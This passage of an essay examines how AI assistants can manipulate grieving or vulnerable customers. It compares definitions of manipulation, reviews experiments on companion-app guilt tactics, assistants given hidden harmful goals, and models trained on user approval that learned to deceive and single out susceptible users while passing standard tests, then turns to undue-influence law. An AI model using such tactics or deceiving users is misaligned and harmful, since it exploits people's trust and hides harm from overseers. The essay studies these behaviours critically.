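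This definition may cover too much. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, discusses a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because sound arguments win elections. Klenk counts this as manipulation, although the voters hear exactly what an honest politician would have told them, and concedes that a great many ordinary sales would also qualify. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives dressing up for a job interview as an example of influence that doesn't look like manipulation. Yet a candidate who wears a suit only because suits impress interviewers seems to meet both conditions of the definition.

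Klenk answers that manipulation isn't always wrong. This makes the broad definition easier to accept, but it also weakens the accusation of manipulation, because a critic who uses the word in Klenk's sense still has to explain what is bad about a particular case.

### Four features of manipulation by AI

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, do not settle on a single definition. They describe four features that a definition might include:

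- **Incentive:** influencing people in a certain way earns the system a better score in training.
- **Intent:** the system's behaviour looks like the result of reasoning or planning about how to achieve its objective. This doesn't require consciousness.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware, to some degree, of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- **Harm:** on one proposal, the person would have been better off overall if the system had not acted.

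Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. If an insurer rewards its assistant for deposits kept, the diagram includes this path:

assistant's reply → widow's belief → money stays in the account → higher score.

The assistant has an incentive to influence the widow's belief because its reply affects its score through that belief. It may not act on this incentive, though, because training may have been too short or the model may never have produced the wording that would raise its score.

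Intent is hard to establish in a machine because researchers have not agreed on how to measure it. But if a definition of manipulation leaves out intent, a system could count as manipulative for producing a single harmful reply by chance while trying out different responses.

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert, because people who know about an influence are persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Janice doesn't fit either description, since she didn't welcome the guilt but could still have gone to New York.

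Judging harm requires a comparison, and the choice of comparison is partly a value judgement. The comparison is fairly easy for the widow's money. A reply that leads her to keep the money with the insurer for a year costs her $6,000 compared with the plain and complete reply. It would be much harder to put a value on comfort, or on loyalty to a company her husband chose.

### When nobody chose the tactic

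Suppose an insurer has software write 20 closing sentences, try them on bereaved customers and keep the one that gets customers to leave the most money in the insurer's accounts. That sentence could appeal to a dead husband's wishes, even if no employee wrote or read it. Klenk points out that website owners can already use software that tests designs on real visitors and automatically installs the most effective one.

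This isn't manipulation under Susser and colleagues' definition, because the insurer intended to keep deposits but not to influence anyone covertly. Nor is it manipulation under Noggle's 1996 definition, since nobody was trying to induce a faulty belief or feeling. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation for testing models, and its definition also requires the influence to be deliberate. It would be odd if a company could avoid the charge of manipulation by automating the choice.

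Klenk's definition covers the case. The sentence's function is to keep deposits, and the software selected it without regard to whether it gave customers good reasons. Klenk argues that a function of this kind can take the place of a human intention.

Simply dropping the requirement of intention would make the definition of manipulation too broad. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* describes a man called Daniel who is suddenly overcome by a desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a past relationship. Another person caused this desire without engaging Daniel's reason, but didn't manipulate him. Klenk's definition can exclude this case if the other person's effect on Daniel serves no purpose.

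Another solution is to keep the intention requirement but apply it to the company. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring intention from the aims of the designers or the product, or holding someone responsible for foreseeable effects, as negligence law does. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that manipulation requires only the aim of getting people to do what one wants, combined with recklessness about the means. This seems right for the insurer. It measured only deposits, and it could have foreseen that a search for whatever works on grieving people might lead to appeals to guilt. Its excuse is weaker still if someone reads the winning sentence and leaves it in place.

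The charge of manipulation is harder to sustain if nobody was optimising for sales. If the assistant agrees with the widow's mistake because the developer trained it on users' approval, Klenk's definition may still apply, but the goal was a good rating, not her deposit. If it picked up the habit from human writing, there may have been no relevant goal at all. Klenk argues in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* that a person can be manipulated without anyone intending it, provided that an injustice explains that person's behaviour, so the widow might still be a victim of manipulation.

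### Condolences, anger and delay

An insurance employee who is sincerely sorry about a customer's loss might write two sentences of condolence and then describe a savings account. The condolence is not hidden, and sorrow is a fitting response to a death. It also doesn't meet Klenk's first condition, because the employee wrote it to console the customer, not to sell the account. It would be different if the company kept the sentences only because they increased sales. One way to tell is to check whether the company also sends condolences when it has nothing to sell.

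A soothing tone is more troubling when the customer has good reason to be angry. Suppose a home insurer offers $12,000 for damage when its policy, fairly read, covers up to $20,000. When the customer complains, the assistant replies that it understands how exhausting this has been and wants to make things as easy as possible. The customer calms down and accepts the offer, though the assistant has told no lies.

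Noggle's definition best explains what is wrong here. The customer's anger suits the situation and might have led to an appeal. An insurer that knows the offer is low and tries to soothe that anger is trying to make the customer's emotions less appropriate. The hidden-influence definition applies only if the customer can't easily see what the soothing is for. Klenk's applies if the insurer chose the tone to close complaints. Calming people down is not wrong in itself, since a calmer customer may write a better appeal. The same gentle tone would be hard to fault if the assistant also explained how to challenge the offer.

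Warmth can also persuade people to protect themselves. An assistant might gently urge a widow to wait a few weeks and talk to an independent adviser. This influence is open and doesn't depend on a false belief or a misplaced emotion. But if the company chose the gentle tone only because people obey it, even good advice is manipulative under Klenk's definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which a friend manipulates a woman into keeping her resolution not to return to an abusive partner. Many people would think the friend was right overall but should have used a more honest method if one was available.

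In the insurer example, waiting also benefits the insurer, because the money stays in its account. The widow loses about $500 for each month she delays. Urging her to wait is easier to defend if the assistant also tells her this, because she can then decide whether the time is worth the money.

### The simulated grandmother

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, of the University of Cambridge, invented a scenario in which a mourner receives advertising in a dead relative's voice. Bianca lost her grandmother Laura seven years ago. She uploads Laura's text and voice messages to an app called MaNana, which builds a simulation of Laura that she can call or text. The app costs €50 a month, but Bianca chooses the free version, which puts occasional advertisements in the simulation's messages.

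At first the simulation impresses Bianca by imitating her grandmother Laura's accent and even her typing errors. Then a premium trial ends and the advertisements begin. One evening, while Bianca is making spaghetti carbonara from her grandmother's recipe, the simulation advises her to order a portion from a delivery service instead, which Laura would never have suggested. Bianca feels that she has disrespected her grandmother's memory, but the app gives her no way to dispose of the simulation.

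In the Science News interview *Should we use AI to resurrect digital ‘ghosts’ of the dead?*, Nowaczyk-Basińska called this "a very sneaky product placement". It is less clear whether it counts as hidden influence. Bianca agreed to advertisements and recognised this one at once, so under the definition by Susser and colleagues it is at most a failed attempt at manipulation. It would be a better example of a successful one if a user took the suggestion as something Laura might have said.

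Under Noggle's definition, the advertisement is manipulative if the company wants Bianca to transfer her trust in Laura to a business that Laura never recommended. Klenk's definition applies even more easily, since the app uses Laura's voice to sell meals, not to give Bianca a reason to buy one. Of the features Carroll and colleagues list, the incentive is clear, but the financial harm is no more than the price of a dinner. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska are more concerned about the dignity of the dead, which a financial measure of harm would miss.

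Bianca's consent to advertising weakens the charge of secrecy but doesn't make the method good. The company could have shown the same advertisement in a labelled box beside the conversation, which would have given Bianca the same information about the delivery service without her grandmother's apparent endorsement.

### The case that all commercial warmth is manipulative

Some critics might consider these distinctions too generous. They could argue as follows:

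1. Warm words signal that the speaker cares about the customer.
2. An assistant doesn't care about the customer, and the company that deploys it cares about money.
3. Customers rely on the signal when they make decisions.
4. The company uses warm words because it profits from this reliance.

If all four premises are true, the company profits from trust it knows is misplaced. That would be manipulation under Noggle's and Klenk's definitions, and usually under the hidden-influence definition too. The argument doesn't require any false statement about money, so if it is right, the insurer's warm and complete reply would be manipulative along with the misleading ones.

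The first premise is only partly true. "I'm so sorry about your husband" can express personal feeling, but in a business letter it is also a courtesy. Few recipients conclude that the sender is grieving. They may reasonably conclude that the company will treat them with consideration, and the company can do so.

This also weakens the second premise. Even if an assistant feels nothing, the people who run the company can show concern for customers by giving them complete information, allowing them time and making a human easy to reach. The assistant's warmth is then not a false signal of how the company will behave. But if the assistant claims to have been worrying about the widow all night, no company policy could make that true.

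There is some evidence against the third premise. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all participants regarded a chatbot's empathy as a programmed imitation, and most thought that real caring required inner feelings that chatbots can't have. People who believe this are not deceived about the machine's feelings, but its tone could still influence them. Klenk describes a marketing expert who sees through the baby product advertisements she keeps seeing online, yet begins to doubt her decision not to have children. A customer may also not know that an AI is involved. For example, employees are responsible for Allstate's AI-drafted claims emails, so a reader could easily mistake the AI's sympathy for an employee's.

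As for the fourth premise, profit alone doesn't make influence manipulative. A shop assistant who truthfully explains why one coat is warmer than another also hopes to make a sale. Companies may also use a kind tone because it makes a difficult conversation less painful. The premise is true of some companies and false of others, so it can't support a conclusion about all of them.

Defenders of commercial warmth can add that a human call-centre worker may read condolences from a script to dozens of strangers a day without feeling much for any of them. If that isn't manipulation, a lack of feeling can't be what makes an assistant manipulative. Critics could respond that scripted human sympathy is manipulative too, but then their complaint is about customer service in general rather than AI.

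The comparison doesn't excuse everything an assistant might do. An employee can feel uneasy about a script and depart from it, and a customer may notice that the employee doesn't mean it. One participant in the chatbot study similarly said that a person's reactions, unlike an AI's, can reveal whether their empathy is real. A company can also test an assistant's wording on far more people, and far more consistently, than it could test a human script. These differences are good reasons to watch commercial warmth closely, but they don't make all of it manipulative.

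### The insurer's replies under each definition

The definitions differ less on the honest replies than on the misleading ones. In the table, "AI features" means the four features Carroll and colleagues describe.

| Reply to the widow | Hidden influence | Faulty belief or feeling | Indifference to reasons | AI features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and complete | No | No | Only if the insurer used it purely because it works | No covertness or harm |
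| Warm, with the same content | No | No | Only if the insurer used it purely because it works | No covertness or harm |
| Warm, agreeing with her mistake | Yes, if intended | Yes, if intended | Yes, if selected to keep deposits | Covertness and likely harm; incentive and intent depend on the system |
| Warm, invoking her husband | Disputed | Yes, if the insurer knows the appeal is baseless | Yes, if selected to keep deposits | Likely harm and partial covertness; incentive and intent depend on the system |

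The complete replies are acceptable under every definition except, sometimes, Klenk's. Suppose the insurer finds that customers who hear both interest rates trust it more and leave more money in its account. If it gives the rates only for that reason, it resembles the politician with the sound arguments. The widow still gets the truth and can act on it. Klenk's definition does capture the fact that the insurer would stop being honest if honesty became unprofitable, but it would be strange to say that the reply had wronged her.

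The reply that confirms the widow's mistake is deception if the insurer arranged it. She believes something false about her own money and has no reason to suspect it. If the wording was an accident of training, the hidden-influence and faulty-belief definitions do not apply, but she could lose just as much, and the insurer still owes her a correction.

The definitions disagree most about the appeal to her husband's memory. The widow can see that the insurer is using it to encourage her to stay, just as Janice can see what her father is doing, so on that reading the influence is open. But she can't see from the reply that the account pays three percentage points less than a comparable one, or that the insurer profits from the difference. Whether the influence counts as hidden therefore depends on whether the definition requires the emotional appeal to be hidden or the reason for making it.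 Klenk criticises the hidden-influence definition for leaving this kind of question unanswered.

Under Noggle's definition, the reply is manipulative because the insurer uses it to press her to feel an obligation without grounds. Its file contains no evidence of where her husband wanted the money kept. If the file had contained a letter from him asking her to leave the money there, her wish to honour him would be a real reason to do so, and mentioning the letter would not be manipulative in itself. Under Klenk's definition, mentioning it could still be manipulative if the insurer would have made the same appeal without the letter.

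The wording alone often can't settle such questions. As Klenk notes, "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or a fair reminder. To find out why an assistant uses a sentence, an auditor would need the system prompt, the training goals and the results of any tests on customers. But the auditor could object to the insurer's misleading replies without these, because one contains a false statement about the widow's rights, and the other claims to know what her husband wanted and omits both interest rates.

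## Experiments on emotional tactics and company incentives

How much harm the insurer's misleading replies could do depends on whether emotional tactics change people's behavior and whether commercial interests lead assistants to use them. Several large experiments provide some evidence, but none recruited bereaved people or tested whether a warm tone alone leads customers to make worse financial decisions.

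### How companion apps answer a goodbye

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues studied how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. They found that 11% to 20% of users, depending on the data set, explicitly said goodbye before leaving, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). On some apps, more than half did so after longer conversations.

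The researchers collected 1,200 replies to goodbyes, 200 from each of six popular apps. Each time they started a fresh conversation, let the app's character answer four messages, and then sent a scripted farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people independently classified the replies and almost always agreed. They identified six tactics, listed here with the share of manipulative replies that used each:

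- Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?" (34%)
- Implying that leaving hurts the character, as in "I exist solely for you, remember?" (21%)
- Pressing the user to answer a question, as in "Why? Are you going somewhere?" (20%)
- Hinting that the user will miss something, such as a selfie the character has just taken (16%)
- Acting as if the user needs permission to leave, for example by describing the character grabbing the user's arm (13%)
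- Carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye (3%)

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.

The rate of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. An earlier version of the paper gave an overall rate of 43%, and a later one gave 37.4%. The published counts support the later figure, which is the average for the five apps that used the tactics (374 of 1,000 replies). Including Flourish lowers the average to 31.2%. The four apps with the highest rates average 43.4%, which is close to the earlier figure, but this may be a coincidence.

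### What the wellness app shows about incentives

Flourish is a mental health and wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal commitment to a stated social purpose. Its lack of manipulative replies is unlikely to be luck, since an app that sent them 1.5% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of showing none in 200 replies.

Flourish differs from the other five apps in its purpose as well as its legal form, and probably in its instructions and designers. Any of these differences could explain the result, so the comparison doesn't show that companies manipulate users because they profit from it. Rates among the other five apps also ranged from 13.5% to 59%, so a commercial interest in engagement cannot by itself determine how an app behaves. A better test would follow one app before and after it changed how it charged its users.

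De Freitas and colleagues also could not tell whether developers had asked for the tactics or the models had learned them in training. Flourish does show that a companion app can let users leave without such tactics.

### Why people stay, and what it costs the company

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. When participants sent a farewell, Jessie replied with either a polite goodbye or one of five tactics from the apps. Participants could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. The experiment did not test the sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, although the Gazette reports that all six worked.

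In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange that ended with one of the same tactics or a neutral reply. They then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint of something to miss | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
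| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Leaving hurts the character | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The study's best-known result, that manipulation increased engagement up to 14-fold, comes from the messages column:

(3.60 − 0.23) ÷ 0.23 ≈ 14.7.

The multiple is large mainly because people who got a polite goodbye hardly ever wrote again. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic added between three and four messages and less than 90 seconds to the conversation. That is far too little to describe users as trapped, but it could still be valuable to an app with millions of them.

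Curiosity partly explained the effect of hinting at something to miss. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after all five tactics, but it did not make them stay longer, which is consistent with their giving short, irritated answers. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Guilt did not explain the effect either, perhaps because participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. These explanations are less certain than the effect itself because participants rated their feelings only after deciding whether to continue.

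The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% the participant was polite about it. Some reassured the chatbot or offered to come back later. Being polite therefore kept people on the app after they had decided to leave.

In another experiment, with 1,160 adults recruited to represent the US population, hinting that users would miss something worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation. The tactic doesn't seem to depend on an established relationship.

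The tactics that made people angry could lose a company customers. Restraint and claims of being hurt raised people's intention to quit by more than 20 points, and made them more inclined to criticise the app to others and to say its maker deserved to be sued. One participant in the earlier experiment posted a screenshot of Jessie's farewell on Reddit, where others called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive".

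Hinting that users would miss something had no such drawback, although it kept people longest. The comparison may have understated its drawbacks, because the neutral reply in that experiment was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which could have put people off as well. But if the result is right, companies can't rely on customers' complaints to reveal their most effective tactic. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026) adds that curiosity was less likely to keep people in the conversation if they perceived an intent to manipulate, so noticing the tactic offers some protection.

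None of these experiments selected people in distress, and they measured time and words rather than money. For an insurer's assistant, the nearest equivalent to a user's goodbye is a widow saying she wants to withdraw the $200,000. The assistant could reply, "Before you do that, there's something you should know about your husband's policy." She might well read on, but a few extra minutes would do her almost no harm. She could suffer a serious loss only if the rest of the conversation changed her decision.

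### Assistants with a hidden aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured changes in decisions directly. The study recruited 233 adults through the Chinese platform WeChat and the British research site Prolific. Each participant considered three situations, either all about purchases (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and clothes from an online shop) or all about emotional problems (low self-esteem, a conflict with a friend and criticism at work).

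Each situation had four options, one of which was best for the person described. The harmful purchases were a product that might not exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low initial price but continuing fees. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant over at least ten turns, and rated them again.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three assistants, all based on GPT-4o:

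- A neutral assistant had instructions to help the user.
- A manipulative assistant had a secret scoring system that gave it 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one.
- A third assistant had the same secret aim and a list of manipulation techniques from psychology.

All three also had information about the participant's personality from a questionnaire.

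In the purchasing situations, participants moved to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 59.6% with the one that also had the list of techniques, compared with 28.3% with the neutral one. In the emotional situations, the rates were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%, in the same order. Participants moved towards the best purchase in 31.7% of cases with the neutral assistant, compared with about 5% with either manipulative assistant.

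The paper's abstract gives different figures for purchases, 62.3% for the manipulative assistant and 35.8% for the neutral one. The published effect size helps to show which pair is right. Cohen's h measures the gap between two proportions, p₁ and p₂:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂.

The paper reports an h of 0.68, which matches the figures of 61.4% and 28.3%. The figures in the abstract would give only 0.54, so 61.4% and 28.3% are probably correct. On those figures, the hidden aim led to about 33 more harmful shifts per 100 purchasing decisions.

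That number includes people who switched from one harmful option to another, so it overstates how many the assistant talked out of a good choice. But the difference between the groups is large, and because people were randomly assigned to them, the assistant's hidden aim is the likely cause.

The list of techniques made almost no difference to the final decisions. A system prompt that doesn't mention guilt or urgency can therefore still be harmful, and people inspecting one should know that a goal that conflicts with the customer's may be enough. When the assistant had the list, it relied much more on pleasantness than on pressure. Making the user feel good accounted for 30% of its replies about purchases and 46% of those about emotional problems, while guilt trips accounted for 2% and 5%.

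Most participants didn't object. Of those who discussed purchases with the manipulative assistant, 87% found it helpful, compared with 98% for the neutral one. Only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without prompting. The figure was 29% for the assistant with the list of techniques, so using recognised tricks may have made the manipulation easier to notice without making it more effective.

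The experiment still differs considerably from the insurer example. Participants advised an imaginary person and had no money at stake, which may have made them easier to sway. The assistant's instructions were also unusually hostile. A company would more plausibly tell its assistant to recommend the company's own product, which might be a reasonable choice for many customers. The widow's case is closer to the experiment than most because the insurer's account is worse for her than a comparable one elsewhere, but she would be choosing for herself.

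To avoid causing distress, Sabour and colleagues also excluded anyone with a current physical or mental illness. The trial therefore can't show whether people in distress are easier to manipulate. Lower self-esteem was associated with more harmful shifts in the purchasing situations, but the researchers examined many personal characteristics, and one association of that strength could easily appear by chance.

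### AI debt collectors

Persuading people to act against their immediate interests is harder when it costs them money. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese online lender that used both AI and human callers to pursue late payments. Both tried to get borrowers to promise to pay. The AI callers could understand speech, answer questions and warn borrowers about the consequences of not paying.

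Each month the company took a random tenth of the newly overdue debts above 300 yuan (about $42) and divided them into two halves. AI made the calls for one half until the fifth day, and people made them for the other. From the sixth day, people handled every case. The researchers compared how much each group had repaid, valued in today's money, as a share of the amount first overdue:

AI's shortfall = (repaid to human callers − repaid to AI callers) ÷ amount first overdue.

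By the fifth day, AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than human callers, or 120 yuan less on a payment of 1,000 yuan. After people took over the AI's cases, the gap narrowed to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, but it barely narrowed over the following 11 months. Borrowers first contacted by AI were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments.

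A natural experiment gave a similar result. The company left nearly all debts of 300 yuan or less with AI permanently, so the researchers could compare borrowers just below and just above that threshold, who should be much alike in other ways. The AI's shortfall peaked at 9 points after about a month and was still about 5 points after a year.

The gap remained when the researchers looked only at the first call each borrower answered, though human callers also telephoned more often, which might explain some of the overall difference. Borrowers who spoke to AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay, and they were less likely to keep the promises they made. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine and less ashamed of breaking it.

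Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors* reports a compatible finding from 11 European countries, where people reacted to scripted collection calls from a human or an AI voice. Feeling less judged could benefit someone ashamed of a debt, even if it makes the lender's calls less effective.

These results are evidence against the idea that AI is always more persuasive than people, but they aren't very reassuring. The technology is old, since the company's AI improved most between August and October 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Borrowers also had to give up money, whereas the widow can accept the insurer's account by doing nothing.

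AI has done better at selling. Choi and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Luo and others in which AI callers matched skilled human callers at persuading borrowers to accept an attractive loan renewal. The AI callers' success rate fell by 80% when they disclosed at the start of the conversation that they were AI. AI may therefore sell well partly because customers think they are talking to a person.

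Choi and colleagues cite research by Laudenbach and Siegel, who found that human bank agents with more likeable voices were especially effective at getting late borrowers to pay. The Chinese lender did not test whether an AI's warm wording has the same effect.

People with overdue debts may well be anxious, but Choi and colleagues report no measure of distress in the trial. The borrowers were also mostly young (about 70% of the company's customers were under 30), so they differ from most widows in age as well as in their reason for worrying.

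AI can help a lender collect debts without talking to borrowers. *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection* describes a Dutch field experiment in which an algorithm that decided which borrowers to call produced more repayments with fewer calls than human collection officers did. The algorithm drew useful signals from collectors' notes about borrowers. Choosing whom to call is harmless in itself and spares some people unnecessary calls, but an assistant that can identify which customers are likely to respond could also treat the most susceptible ones differently.

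### Learning to single out susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that a model can learn to manipulate users without being told to. They trained small language models on approval from simulated users. A second model played the users and judged the replies, so no real people took part.

Training ran in rounds, each using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the latest conversations. The main model, Llama-3-8B, had already been through safety training, but harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds.

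The model learned to encourage users who wanted support for drug use or violence. When a flight booking failed because of an error the user couldn't see, it claimed that the booking had succeeded. When people asked about politics, it agreed with even their most extreme views.

In the most important experiment, only some of the users in therapy-like conversations approved of harmful encouragement. The model learned to give it to those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. It identified the susceptible users from clues in their background information. Some descriptions implied that the user was gullible or overdependent, but the effect also appeared without such descriptions.

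A calculation with invented figures shows why training rewards this. Suppose that honest advice gets an approval score of 0.8 from ordinary users and 0.4 from susceptible ones, while harmful encouragement gets 0.2 and 0.9. If 2% of users are susceptible, the average scores are:

- Honest with everyone: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.792.
- Harmful with everyone: 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.214.
- Harmful only with susceptible users: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802.

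Singling out the susceptible users raises the average by only 0.01, but training can still produce this behavior. The problem is also hard to detect, because a company that checks a random sample of conversations would find that 98 in 100 were fine, and its average satisfaction score would go up.

Standard tests also failed to detect the harmful behaviour. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training data, even when they made up as much as 75% of it, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

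Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but it sometimes produced subtler manipulation. In the booking conversations, the model stopped falsely telling users that their bookings had succeeded and instead learned to discourage them from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

Williams and colleagues also let one of the trained models write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence of intent. But the finding does mean that auditors shouldn't treat kind reasons in an assistant's written reasoning as proof that its advice is sound.

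How much this matters outside the simulation depends on how realistic the users were. The researchers call one of their four settings unrealistic. In it, users who followed harmful advice then had a good experience and rated the model highly. The researchers argue that the result would hold even if only a small minority of real users approved of advice that harmed them. That seems plausible, because people rated flattering advice about their own conflicts more highly than critical advice. However, the researchers did not show that a deployed assistant learned to target such people.

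An insurer could create a similar incentive by rewarding its assistant when customers keep their deposits with the company. Most customers might respond best to a plain statement of the interest rates, but a few recently widowed customers might respond better to a mention of their husbands. An assistant trained on these responses could learn to tell the two groups apart, and an employee testing it as an ordinary customer would see only the plain statement. This example extrapolates from the work of Williams and colleagues, who rewarded approval rather than deposits.

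### A month with a relationship-seeking model

Companies may also benefit if people become attached to an assistant. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly varied how relationship-seeking a model was. A relationship-seeking model jokes, expresses emotions, claims experiences of its own and shows a personal interest in the user, which goes well beyond offering condolences in a letter about insurance.

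To control the behaviour precisely, the researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to relationship-seeking. They added a multiple of that direction, v, as the model processed each conversation:

changed activations = ordinary activations + λ × v.

With λ at 0, the model behaved normally. Positive values made it more relationship-seeking, and negative ones made it colder and more formal. Participants could not easily undo the setting by asking the model to change its style, as they could with a system prompt.

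The main trial recruited 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender and race. Each talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal topics and half debated government policy. Another 1,506 people had a single session. The researchers did not select anyone for being in distress, although they measured depression, anxiety, loneliness and wellbeing.

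At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. They never rated the relationship-seeking versions significantly more helpful. A company that tests an assistant's tone in a single session may therefore overestimate how much customers will like it a month later.

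Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Over the month, people who used the relationship-seeking versions reported 6 points more sadness when the week's conversations ended, and their sense of being understood was 10 points higher. They also relied on the model slightly more and became more interested in having an AI companion. Most of these effects peaked at a moderate setting (λ = 0.5), perhaps because the model became off-putting at the strongest one. Models released in 2025 had a typical setting of about 0.3, fairly close to the peak.

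The extra attachment brought no measurable benefit to emotional or social health and caused no measurable harm on average. People's mood improved a little after each conversation, but the improvement shrank over the month.

Some people can fare worse than the averages suggest. The researchers classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, a pattern associated with dependence. They estimated that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, an increase of about 4 percentage points. Among those who also discussed emotional topics, it was one for every 11. The pattern is based on whether people's ratings rose or fell, so it isn't a diagnosis of addiction.

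For advice about money, the most relevant measure is reliance, which combined wanting to discuss problems with the AI and using its information or acting on its advice. Relationship-seeking raised reliance by less than 3 points, while discussing emotional topics instead of politics raised it by nearly 9. Some of the second increase was inevitable, since policy debates give people little advice to act on. But it suggests that a conversation's subject can matter more than the assistant's tone. A widow writing about her husband's death has chosen an emotional subject, even if the assistant answers plainly.

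Friendliness may not explain all of these effects, because the relationship-seeking versions were also more sycophantic. In the researchers' tests, sycophancy rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest, though these tests covered a slightly wider range of settings than the researchers used with participants. People may have become attached partly because the model agreed with them.

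A single session had no effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later. A widow who asks her insurer two questions is therefore unlikely to become attached to its assistant, however warm it sounds. But Sabour and colleagues' participants changed their choices after one conversation, so an assistant with a hidden aim may be able to influence her even if she isn't attached to it. Attachment is more of a concern with a bereavement app that a family uses for the year or so it can take to settle an estate, especially if the app later introduces them to an insurer's sales agent.

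## Undue influence in law

Undue influence is a legal ground for setting aside a transaction that someone obtained by abusing another person's trust or by applying improper pressure. It can undo a gift or contract even if the person who made it understood the terms and was not lied to. The doctrine seems to suit the case of a grieving customer whom a consoling assistant steered into a bad decision, though no court seems to have applied it this way yet.

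### Pressure and abuse of trust

*Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, is a leading English authority on undue influence. The court heard eight appeals about wives who had put up their share of the family home as security for their husbands' debts. In seven of them, the wife argued that the bank could not enforce the agreement because her husband had used undue influence. Hill's *Undue Influence* (2025) still lists the decision among the most prominent on the subject. The UK Supreme Court took up undue influence again in June 2025.

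Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all the other judges supported, described two broad forms of undue influence. One consists of open acts of improper pressure, such as unlawful threats. The other arises when one person takes unfair advantage of another's trust or dependence. Such cases may involve no visible persuasion, because people who trust an adviser often agree to whatever the adviser proposes. In a Victorian example, a father who was short of money got his inexperienced children to pledge their future inheritance for his mortgage debts.

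Since abuse of trust may leave little direct evidence, courts allow people to prove it by inference:

1. The person shows that they trusted the other party with their financial affairs.
2. They show that the transaction calls for an explanation, because ordinary motives such as friendship, family loyalty or charity do not readily account for it.
3. The court can then infer undue influence unless the other party produces satisfactory evidence against it.

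Lawyers call this presumed undue influence. For a few relationships, including solicitor and client or doctor and patient, courts assume that one party had influence over the other, so the person doesn't have to prove that they placed trust in the other party. Marriage is not one of these relationships. Banks don't normally have this kind of influence over their customers either, although Lord Nicholls accepted that in exceptional cases they may. A life insurer's customer would probably also have to prove the trust.

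The second step prevents absurd results. Without it, a solicitor who received a Christmas present from a client would have to prove that it was freely given. If the client instead gave the solicitor a house, a court would expect a good explanation. The greater the disadvantage to the vulnerable person, the more convincing the explanation has to be.

### What independent advice can prove

The other party can try to rebut the inference by showing that the person took independent advice before going ahead. An outside adviser can normally make sure that someone understands what they are about to do, which makes it more likely that the decision was their own. But the House of Lords recognised that someone can fully understand a large gift and still make it under another person's influence, so the court has to decide, on all the evidence, whether the advice freed them from that influence.

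In the insurer example, an independent adviser can quickly correct the widow's mistaken belief that the money must stay in the insurer's account, even if the assistant has confirmed it. But if the assistant has told her that keeping the money there would honour her husband, she might learn both interest rates and still feel that moving it would be disloyal. The adviser would need to talk to her about that feeling as well as the rates. A statement in the chat that she is free to seek advice would prove very little unless she got some.

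### A trust deed signed in grief

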